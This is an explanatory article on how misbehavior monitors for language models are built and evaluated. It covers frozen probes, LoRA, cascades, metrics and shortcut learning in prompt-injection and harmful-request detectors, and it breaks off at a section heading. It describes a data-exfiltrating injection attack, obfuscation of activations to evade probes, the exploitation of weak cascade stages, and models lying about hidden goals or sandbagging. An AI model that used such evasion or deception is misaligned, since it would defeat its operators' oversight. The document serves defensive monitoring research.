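# How much to adapt a misbehavior monitor, and what adaptation does to its robustness

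## What a misbehavior monitor is and the ways to adapt one

A misbehavior monitor is a classifier that checks a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states for conduct the model's operators want to stop, and returns a score. When the score passes a threshold, the operators' system can block the answer, alert a person or send the conversation to a slower check. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they developed their monitors at Google DeepMind because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably enough on its own.

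Anyone building a misbehavior monitor has to decide how much of a neural network to train. The smallest option adds a few thousand trained weights to an otherwise unchanged model, and the largest retrains every weight in a network. In some measurements, more training makes a monitor fit known examples better but handle new data and attackers worse. Other measurements contradict this. To interpret these results, readers need to know what the options are, where the trained weights sit and what the scores mean.

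### What monitors look for

Deception is the hardest target to define, because the word usually implies intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid this problem by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model itself believes to be false. In one of their tests, two models use the same words to deny having a certain hidden goal, but one of them does have it and is lying. Nobody could tell the lie from the honest denial using only the text.

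Harmful intent usually shows in the request. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) pair a question about which home printer makes passable twenty pound notes with one that asks the same about stage money. The two questions share almost every word, but only the first user is planning a crime. The harm can also lie in the model's reply, since the model may refuse a harmful request or help with it, so Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, label each stretch of a conversation separately.

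Injected instructions come from text written by strangers, not from the user or the model. An agent may find them in the emails, web pages or files it reads on a user's behalf, and they tell it to do something the user never asked for. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an outsider sent one specially written email and the assistant passed internal data to the outsider without the user clicking on anything. A monitor must not flag instructions that are not injections, such as a colleague's email asking people to bring a laptop to a meeting.

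### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, and the final layer's output determines the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces 32,000 activation vectors for a conversation of 1,000 tokens, or about 131 million numbers.

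The model has to compute its activations to answer the user, whether or not anybody is monitoring it. If harmful requests tend to push those activations in one direction and harmless requests do not, a very small classifier can use them to tell the two apart.

### From a frozen probe to full fine-tuning

The cheapest monitor is a frozen probe, a small classifier trained on activations while every weight of the model stays fixed. In its standard form, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as its baseline for detecting deception, the probe computes

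p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is an activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds everything up. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the sum z into the range from 0 to 1: a sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 about 0.05. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out high on the harmful examples and low on the harmless ones. (A conversation has many tokens and so many vectors; how to combine them is a design choice of its own.)

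If the activations have 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,096 weights plus b, or 4,097 trained parameters. Probes used in practice vary in size. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Wu and Wei train one probe with 3,584 weights that uses a single layer and another with 100,352 weights that uses all layers. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a more elaborate probe that carries information forward from token to token. It has about 350,000 parameters, which is fewer than one for every million in the 501-billion-parameter model it monitors.

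Partial retraining goes further. The builder copies the last layers of the model and trains the copy as a classifier, while the earlier layers stay unchanged and are shared by the original model and the classifier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with the last layer alone, then the last two, four, eight and so on, up to half of the network. The retrained layers learn to answer a fixed question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not".

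LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, spreads a small change over many layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a network needs for a new task is much simpler than the network itself. For a weight matrix W they keep W fixed and use

W + sBA

in its place. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA is as large as W, but the small number r, the rank, limits how complicated it can be. Training starts with B at zero, so that the adapted network begins as an exact copy of the original. The scale factor s sets how strongly the correction counts. Hu and colleagues use s = α/r, with α a constant that the builder picks, while Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, use α/√r. The choice matters more than it may seem: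 with α = 64 and r = 16, s is 4 under one convention and 16 under the other.

At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072 parameters, 1/128 as many as the 16.8 million in W. Alderete and colleagues applied LoRA at the same rank to every linear layer of a network with 396 million parameters, which meant training 8.1 million.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a pretrained model. It produces a complete new network for each task, which takes a lot of compute to train and a lot of space to store. Hu and colleagues report that one copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, takes up 350 gigabytes, while a small set of LoRA weights that adapts it takes up 35 megabytes.

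These options differ in how many weights they train and in how early in the network they can change the computation, and the two don't always increase together. In a conventional design with vectors of 4,096 numbers, one layer contains roughly 200 million weights, about twelve times as many as the square matrix above. Rank-16 LoRA on every matrix of all 32 layers would train about 38 million. Retraining a single layer therefore trains more weights than LoRA does across the whole network, but LoRA can alter the computation from the first layer onward, while the retrained layer can only work with the output of the layers below it. A comparison of more and less adaptation should state whether it varies the number of weights trained or how early the changes begin.

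### Where the trained weights sit

Monitors differ in where their trained weights sit as well as in how many weights are trained. The label "LoRA monitor", for example, can refer to two designs with access to quite different evidence. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) add LoRA weights to a separate 7-billion-parameter model that receives only the text of a conversation. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) add them to the monitored model itself but keep them switched off until the conversation is over. The model then answers a question about its own behavior with the LoRA weights switched on, using the internal states left by the unaltered model.

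There are four places to put the weights.

| Where the trained weights sit | What the monitor has access to | Added computation, as a share of the monitored model's |
|---|---|---|
| A reader attached to the monitored model | Its activations, token by token | About 0.1% |
| A branch from the monitored model | The activations at and after the branching point | About 4% for one retrained layer |
| A separate network | The text | 0.6% to 25% for smaller networks, about 100% for one of similar size |
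| The monitored model itself | Everything the model computes | Little or none, but its behavior may change |

The percentages for readers, branches and smaller networks come from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who call some of them illustrative because the true values depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models. The figure for a network of similar size follows from Kramár and colleagues' remark that a second model of comparable ability could double the cost.

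A reader such as a probe needs little additional computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations it uses. Guan and colleagues estimate that a text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a probe on the monitored model. This advantage holds only while the probe is attached to the model that is producing the text. Replaying the conversation through another model to obtain activations takes a full additional pass. The probe also has to fit into the software that serves the model. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss in output speed with 64 simultaneous users and a separate graphics processor for the probe.

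A branch takes more compute, partly because the model usually has to process an appended question before the retrained layers can answer it, but it can do more with the activations than a weighted sum can. It doesn't change the answers users receive, because the monitored model keeps its own last layers.

Despite their cost, separate networks have practical advantages. They work for builders who have no access to the monitored model's activations, including everyone who rents a model through a commercial interface. They can also hold back a finished answer, or a command that an agent is about to run, until the check is complete. However, they add delay, which Kale and Vishwanath put at around a second per item for a detector of this kind.

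Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reject training the monitored model itself, though they call it the most direct approach. Mixing safety training into the main model can have side effects on its other work, makes the detector harder to patch when someone finds a vulnerability, and complicates an already complex training process.

How much access to activations helps depends on the target. It is decisive for the two models that deny the same hidden goal, since the text contains no clue. In more ordinary cases, the text alone may be nearly enough. Oldfield and colleagues compared a monitor's performance on the model's original computation with its performance on a rerun of the conversation in altered wording or format, and found that the original gave only slightly better results.

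### Measuring a monitor

A monitor assigns each case a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which cases are flagged. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Recall is therefore uninformative without the corresponding false positive rate, so careful studies report recall at a fixed false positive rate. They set the threshold so that, say, 1% of a sample of harmless cases exceeds it, and then measure the share of harmful cases that do. The false positive rate may differ on new data. One probe that Guan and colleagues set to a 1% rate flagged 3.9% of the harmless test cases.

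AUROC removes the threshold altogether. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Suppose two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless cases 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. (The initials stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve of recall against the false positive rate, which comes to the same number.)

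Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it gives much of its weight to thresholds that nobody would use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), a probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but at a 1% false positive rate the best probe found only 43% of the positive cases in the test data. To address this, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a variant of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale so that the low rates count for more.

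Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags and the share of harmless cases that it lets through. It corrects a well-known flaw of plain accuracy, which can be high for a useless classifier when harmful cases are rare. In ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, 7.3% are toxic, and Alderete and colleagues point out that a classifier that calls everything safe would be 92.7% accurate. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss. But balanced accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, and for a deployed monitor they rarely are. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 90%, but it would be unusable on live traffic.

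### Why the false positive rate has to be so low

This is because misbehavior is rare. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At 0.1%, the false alarms fall to about 1,000, and roughly one alarm in twelve is real.

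Developers account for this asymmetry when they choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They are much more lenient about false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system Anthropic tested on live traffic flagged 0.05% of exchanges, where an earlier version had refused 0.38%.

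Rates like these also depend on what counts as one case. Some monitors split a long document into short overlapping windows and flag the document if any window scores too high. If each of N windows has a false positive rate of p and errors on different windows are independent, the false positive rate for a harmless document is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows, where a 1% rate per window becomes 98% per document. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate can therefore be good or useless, depending on whether the rate is per token, window, message, conversation or document.

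### Cascades

A cascade eases the problem by splitting the work. A cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one, which makes the final decision. If the cheap stage costs c1 per case and the expensive stage c2, and the share f of all cases goes on to the expensive stage, the average cost is

c1 + f·c2

In one of the systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, the first stage uses about a third as much computation as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. Counting the second stage as 1, the average computation is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half of what running the second stage on everything would use. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so the way to save more is to use a first stage that needs less computation, such as a probe. With the illustrative figures given above, a probe that uses 0.1% of the monitored model's computation,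 followed by a separate network that uses 25% on a tenth of the traffic, averages 2.6%. Nearly all of that comes from the second stage, so the way to save more is then to pass on fewer cases.

Because almost all traffic is harmless, f is nearly equal to the first stage's false positive rate. A rate of 10% would be too high for a monitor that blocks users directly, but in a first stage it only adds computation. If the second stage then flags 1% of the harmless cases it receives, the cascade as a whole flags 0.1%. Recall also falls, because a harmful case that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage has 95% recall and the second has 90% on the cases it receives, the cascade catches 85.5%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may exploit this, since fooling the weaker monitor is enough.

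Some designs also accept the first stage's result without a further check when its score for harm is very high. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe's result is final when its score is very low or very high, and a language model judges only the cases in between. This saves further calls to the language model, but false alarms with very high scores go uncorrected.

### Four criteria

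A monitor must meet four criteria to stay in service. One is accuracy on data like its training data, at a false positive rate the operator can accept. Another is transfer, which is how much of that accuracy remains under a distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train the monitor and the data it is applied to in use, such as longer conversations or a new application.

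Resistance to attackers is a separate criterion because attackers look for cases that a random sample would hardly ever contain. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the monitor or feedback from it. If the monitor is a probe, the attacker may try obfuscation, which means changing the activations to lower the probe's score while the misbehavior continues.

The last criterion is whether the monitor still works after a developer retrains or replaces the monitored model. Where the trained weights are matters at least as much as how many there are. A probe's weights apply to the activations of one particular model, and Wu and Wei note that every new model needs its own probe, trained on new labels. A separate network that receives only text keeps working after such a change, though the new model's text may differ from the text the network was trained on.

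## Choosing training examples so the monitor learns the misbehavior

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until its scores match the labels on the training examples. The classifier can match them using any feature that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to deception or injected instructions. If every harmful example is longer than every harmless one, a classifier that measures only length fits the labels perfectly. Researchers call length a shortcut here because it predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary connection with what the label stands for.

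Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the danger with mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. For a prompt x with label z and a surface feature φ(x), such as the presence of a certain word, they expect a shortcut when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

In correctly labeled data, intent determines the label, so no feature can be more informative about the label than intent is. But a classifier will tend to rely on the feature φ if φ predicts the label nearly as well as intent does and is simpler to compute, because training can find it more easily.

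The training examples should be chosen before deciding how much to adapt the monitor. A probe on a frozen network can use any shortcut already present in the network's activations, and a fully fine-tuned network can also learn to compute new ones. If the training data contain a shortcut, comparing the two monitors may only show which one fits the shortcut better.

### A near-perfect score from seven numbers

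Kale and Vishwanath demonstrated the problem in October 2026 with probes for injected instructions. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, a Slack account and a travel booking service. An agent calls tools to carry out a user's task, and an attacker has placed text in a file or an email. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models.

They started from the training method that Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. Dong and colleagues record the activations each time the agent is about to act, and label them positive if the latest tool output contains injected text and negative otherwise. Probes trained this way reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models, on attacks, applications and system prompts absent from the training data.

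In such data, the negatives are the other moments of attacked runs, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on. They differ from the positives in timing and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation (such as the step number) and three for the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. The regression had no access to the model or to the content of the text, but it reached 0.91 to 0.98 AUROC, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

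Each attack had harmless counterparts, built to test what the probes responded to. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatted block, including the greeting and the user's signature, but contains a harmless notice, such as a planning review moving to Friday. At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probe flagged a median 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. It had also learned something about injections, since it ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87. The seven numbers reached only 0.65 to 0.75 on the same comparison.

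Dong and colleagues found that the gap between AUROC on the training data and on unseen settings narrowed as the training set grew, and took this as a sign of less reliance on shortcuts. But their test can only detect cues specific to the training settings. AgentDojo places its injections at predictable moments in every application, so a monitor can use position as a cue in both the training and unseen settings.

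The metadata baseline comes from earlier control tests on computer-use agents, which operate websites from screenshots and page text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions through a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and pasted a banner with a malicious instruction over one screenshot in each. A probe separated these steps from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, keeping its place, font and color. The probe separated the gibberish steps from clean ones equally well, at 0.998, but the AUC for malicious banners against gibberish ones was 0.489, about chance.

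The probe may still have relied partly on the banners' meaning. It ranked malicious banners above banners containing harmless instructions with an AUC of 0.718. The test set had only 20 sessions, so the 95% interval around 0.489 is wide (0.327 to 0.647) and doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

The probe scored 0.705 on injections in the page's text and 0.771 on those in a tool's reply, while four metadata numbers scored a perfect 1.000 on both. One of the four, the difference in prompt length between a step and its clean version, guarantees this because it is zero for every harmless case and positive for every attack. The result proves that the test can be passed without reading any text, but a deployed monitor wouldn't have that number, so it doesn't mean a length filter would catch injections in practice.

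### Adding harmless cases that match the attacks

Kale and Vishwanath propose changing only the training data. For each attack in one common format, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as negatives, and the attacker's request in plain text as a positive, so that the formatting no longer predicted the label. They also added the remaining moments of the clean runs. When they trained and tested in the same applications, each model got about 450 to 580 twins, as many look-alikes and as many plain-text attacks, compared with roughly 5,000 standard positives and 12,000 to 19,000 standard negatives.

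With the same classifier before and after, false alarms on clean twins fell from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%. On look-alikes they fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. The table gives medians over the six models, with false alarms measured at the default threshold. "Attacks caught" is the share of attacks the monitor flagged, among those that had fooled the agent, with the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

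| Monitor and training data | Twins flagged, same applications | Look-alikes flagged, same applications | Attacks caught, same applications | Twins flagged, new applications | Look-alikes flagged, new applications | Attacks caught, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 79% | 70% | 94% | 80% |
| Improved probe, standard data | 59% | 95% | 91% | 39% | 81% | 69% |
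| Improved probe, matched data | 17% | 11% | 95% | 6% | 10% | 82% |
| Text filter, standard data | 51% | 81% | 96% | 0% | 3% | 33% |
| Text filter, matched data | 8% | 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38% |

So recall did not fall in familiar applications. Most of its rise over the standard probe came from the better classifier, which already caught 91% with the standard data. The false alarms and recall in the table come from different thresholds, but matched data also reduced false alarms at the stricter threshold, where the improved probe flagged 44% of look-alikes with standard data and 2% with matched data.

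Each addition mainly fixes the shortcut it was designed for. Twins alone reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Look-alikes alone reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Clean moments from other points in the conversation were a poor substitute for twins. When Kale and Vishwanath added the same number of them, the rate on twins fell only to 45%. The benefit of look-alikes also carried over only partly to new formats. For harmless notices in two attack formats that had no look-alikes in training, the false alarm rate fell from 92% to 49%.

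Results were less consistent in new applications. When the probes were trained on two of the four applications and tested on the other two, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched data raised the share of attacks caught, relative to the standard probe, from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B but lowered it from 59% to 54% on Nemotron-Nano-9B. At the default threshold, the improved probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probe flagged 95%.

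When the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, the order reversed, and the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks while the probe trained with matched data caught 74%. A threshold that flags only 1% of normal tool outputs is higher than most clean twins' scores, which hides most of the shortcut's effect. An operator who can calibrate on local traffic and rarely sees look-alikes therefore gains less from matched data.

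The text filter in the table counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output and has no access to activations or position. It also learned the formatting shortcut when trained on standard data, but not when trained on the matched data. It caught more attacks than the probe in familiar applications, but AgentDojo reuses one attacker account per application, and a word-counting filter can memorize an account number. In new applications, it caught 38% of attacks with the old threshold and 87% with a threshold set on the new traffic.

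### What probes for harmful requests had learned

A year earlier, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had found similar failures in probes for malicious inputs. They trained the probes on the activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections. The paper's summary reports drops of 15 to 99 points on other collections, while its detailed results show that the probes lost 4 to 21 points on harmless prompts and 56 to 99 on harmful ones. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B recognized 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection.

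A score that close to zero suggests that the probe relied on a cue that makes harmful requests look harmless. That cue may be sentence form. The probe's harmful examples were forbidden questions and its harmless ones were instructions from Alpaca, while AdvBench phrases most of its harmful requests as commands.

Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find which cues the probes relied on. First they trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, on counts of single words, pairs and triples. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy on held-back prompts, so a classifier hardly needs a language model's activations to do well on the usual test. Next they had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When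 GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so the original phrasing had caused the false positives. Individual words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The models could evidently tell the difference, but the probes had failed to use it. Wang and colleagues conclude that shallow learning is inherent to probing, because neither another type of classifier nor another layer fixed it. Their experiments don't establish this, because they never added matched negatives to the training data, the change that produced most of the drop in false alarms for Kale and Vishwanath.

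### Fine-tuned classifiers take the same shortcuts

If probing were the cause, training the whole network should help. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained every layer of DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text-processing network, on 4,212 synthetic prompts and kept another 1,229 for testing. The data were designed to counter shortcuts. Malicious and harmless instructions both appear inside a quoted document and after it, so a rule based only on position gets 54.4% right. Some harmless prompts use attack vocabulary, such as a question about ignoring whitespace in a programming language. The trained classifier got all 20 of these in the test set right.

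Accuracy was 100% on a random split but fell to 75.5% on a test set that included three kinds of attack absent from training: encoded text, instructions split across several variables, and other languages. Training on a quarter of the examples gave 76.2%, so more data of the same sort did not help. But adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of the remaining attacks of those two kinds and the harmless prompts.

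With the 24 added examples, the classifier learned to treat encoding itself as an attack, because the training data contained no harmless encoded text. Akhi tested this with new prompts in encodings absent from the dataset, such as binary, half of them harmless. Adding the examples raised detection of the malicious prompts from 23.3% to 96.0%, but accuracy on the harmless ones fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Each figure rests on only 50 prompts and three training runs, but a drop of more than 80 points is far too large to be chance. ProtectAI v2, a published detector fine-tuned from the same network, did about as badly, classifying only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts correctly.

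Vocabulary has a similar effect on detectors already in use. Li, Yu and colleagues found that ProtectAI v2 flags 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9% of harmless prompts that contain three words common in attacks. Removing those words lowered the rate to 23.8%. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flags 9.1% of the ordinary prompts and 58.5% of those with the words. Removing the words only lowered its rate to 47.7%, so other features of those prompts must also trigger it.

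Some newer models are much less sensitive to such trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates of 0% to 10.6% for several general safety classifiers on harmless prompts that contain them. But a low rate is less impressive for a general classifier than for a dedicated injection detector, since a model that rarely flags injections will also rarely flag their vocabulary.

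### How few positive examples a probe needs

Matched negatives have to be built from positives, and an operator may have only a handful of confirmed cases of misbehavior. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether plentiful harmless examples can make up for a shortage of positives. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available. One task was to recognize spam among Enron emails, with 1,750 negatives available and activations from Gemma-2-9b. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives available. The test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives.

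The additional negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, averaged over the five best probe designs. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains were only 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on dishonesty.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn another shortcut, GPT-4o-mini's writing style.

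These results are encouraging for ranking, though spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. They are less encouraging for transfer. When the spam probes were moved from emails to text messages, the additional negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points with 1 to 10 positives and by 5.9 points with 50 to 150. The probes may have learned the specifics of ordinary Enron mail from the 1,750 harmless Enron emails. Plentiful negatives from normal traffic and a few matched ones serve different purposes, and a builder with ten confirmed cases can feasibly write a twin and several look-alikes for each by hand.

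### A checklist for the training data

- Pair each harmful example with the same situation minus the misbehavior. For an agent, rerun the task without the attack and take the same moment. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the partner is an honest wrong answer to the same question.

- Fit a baseline that sees only metadata, such as position, length and the number of messages, and test it on the same split as the monitor. Use only numbers that would exist for a single case in live traffic, which rules out the length difference from a clean version. If the baseline comes close to the monitor, the test says little about misbehavior, and the data need work before the monitor does.

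- Add harmless look-alikes in every format that the attacks use, including encoded text, and keep some formats back for testing. Take some from real traffic as well. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites a warning from the creators of one popular set of look-alikes that harmless prompts seeded with trigger words may understate the false alarms on realistic text.

- Split by source, so that prompts from one template or dataset never appear on both sides. In Akhi's random split, 70% of the held-back prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets and could tell from a prompt's activations which one it came from 89% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the source was enough to know the label, and holding out whole datasets lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912.

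## Training a probe on a frozen model

A probe is quick to train once the examples are chosen. The main difficulty is turning the activation vectors of thousands of tokens into one score. The rule for combining these vectors largely determines whether a probe can find a few harmful words in a long document.

### The procedure

The builder first runs every training conversation through the monitored model and records the activations. Some designs add a question at the end of each conversation. The text can come from other models. Alfano and colleagues ran conversations recorded from other models through their monitored model, using the monitored model's chat format. For a probe that uses one layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the activations to disk so that the builder can try new designs without running the language model again. For probes that use every layer, Cunningham, Wei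 and colleagues recommend against saving them, because the files grow with the number of layers.

The next choice is which layer the probe reads. Kramár and colleagues used the one halfway through the network. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers with five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, with each fifth serving once as the test set. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31, based on an earlier run. Alfano and colleagues compared three layers together with other settings and chose layer 26 for their own design and layer 30 for two alternatives.

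Once there is a rule for combining the tokens, the builder fits the weights by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

averaged over the training examples. Here y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the probe's output. A harmful example that scores 0.95 adds 0.05 to the sum, while one that scores 0.05 adds 3.0, so the worst mistakes have the most influence. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of AdamW, a standard optimization method, with the whole training set in every step, and saw little or no overfitting.

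The threshold has to be set on data that wasn't used to fit the probe. Alfano and colleagues set one threshold for user requests and another for the model's replies, then moved both together until the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless validation conversations. On the test set, the false positive rate was 5.4% overall, but it ranged from 2.5% for synthetic conversations to 19% in a small set from one vendor. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, it was 0.56%. An operator who needs a particular false positive rate has to measure it on the traffic the monitor will screen.

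Training starts from random weights, so repeating it gives a different probe each time. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For the median design, this lowered test error by 0.3 percentage points relative to a typical seed, whereas switching from a linear mean probe to the best design lowered it by nearly 4 points. For the moving-average probe, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the typical one. Running several seeds is useful for learning how much the results vary, but choosing a better design reduces error more.

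### Five ways to combine the tokens

Researchers call the combining step pooling. Let h_j be the activation vector of token j in a text of n tokens. The simplest probe scores every token with the same weights w and takes the mean:

f = (1/n) Σ_j w·h_j

The sigmoid then turns f + b into a probability, as before.

The moving-average probe, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed for long texts, takes its weights from a trained mean probe and changes only the scoring. It keeps a running value

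m_j = α(w·h_j) + (1 − α)m_(j−1), with m_0 = 0

and reports the highest m_j in the text. With α = 0.5, each new token halves the influence of everything before it, so m_j mostly reflects the last few tokens.

In the other three designs, as Kramár and colleagues built them, each activation vector first passes through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector y_j. An attention probe then learns which tokens to count. A vector q sets the weight of each token and a vector v sets its score:

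f = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

A probe can have several pairs of q and v, known as heads, and add up their results.

The attention formula seems to require a fresh calculation over the whole text whenever a token arrives, but a short derivation shows otherwise. Write Z_n for the sum in the denominator after n tokens and A_n for the probe's result. A new token with weight exp(s) and score u gives Z_(n+1) = Z_n + exp(s), and the new result is

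A_(n+1) = A_n + β(u − A_n), where β = exp(s)/Z_(n+1)

The system therefore needs to store only two numbers per head, however long the conversation gets.

MultiMax, a design of Kramár and colleagues, drops the averaging and takes the highest-scoring token for each head k:

f = Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j)

Their rolling-window attention probe is a compromise between the two. It computes the attention average inside every window of L consecutive tokens, ten by default, and reports the highest. For one head and a window ending at token t,

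r_t = Σ_(j=t−L+1..t) exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_(j=t−L+1..t) exp(q·y_j), and f = max_t r_t

McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used a plain mean within 40-token windows. A builder can also change the pooling rule after training, for example by training a probe with rolling windows and then scoring new texts with MultiMax.

### Ten harmful tokens among 10,000

Suppose a probe gives every harmless token a score of −3 and every harmful one a score of 3, with b = 0. A text has 10,000 tokens, and ten in a row are harmful. The mean is

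(10 × 3 + 9,990 × (−3)) / 10,000 = −2.994

which the sigmoid turns into 0.0477. Without the harmful passage the mean would be −3 and the output 0.0474. No practical threshold could separate the two.

At one point, a rolling window of ten tokens covers exactly the harmful passage, so its average is 3 and the output is 0.95. The moving average gets almost as high, reaching 3 − 6 × 0.5^10, or 2.994, after ten harmful tokens.

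An attention probe avoids the dilution only if it gives the harmful tokens enough weight. If q·y is 3 higher for harmful tokens, each counts about 20 times as much as a harmless one. In a text of 100 tokens, the ten harmful ones then get 69% of the weight, and the score is 1.1. In the text of 10,000 tokens, they get 2%, and the score is −2.9. For the harmful tokens to get half the weight, the difference in q·y has to be 2.2 in the short text and 6.9 in the long one. Training on short texts does little to produce the larger difference.

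Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in the long text scores 8, a MultiMax probe with a single head scores the whole text 8. A window with equal weights averages that token with nine neighbors at −3 and gets −1.9, which is still on the harmless side.

### The Gemini study

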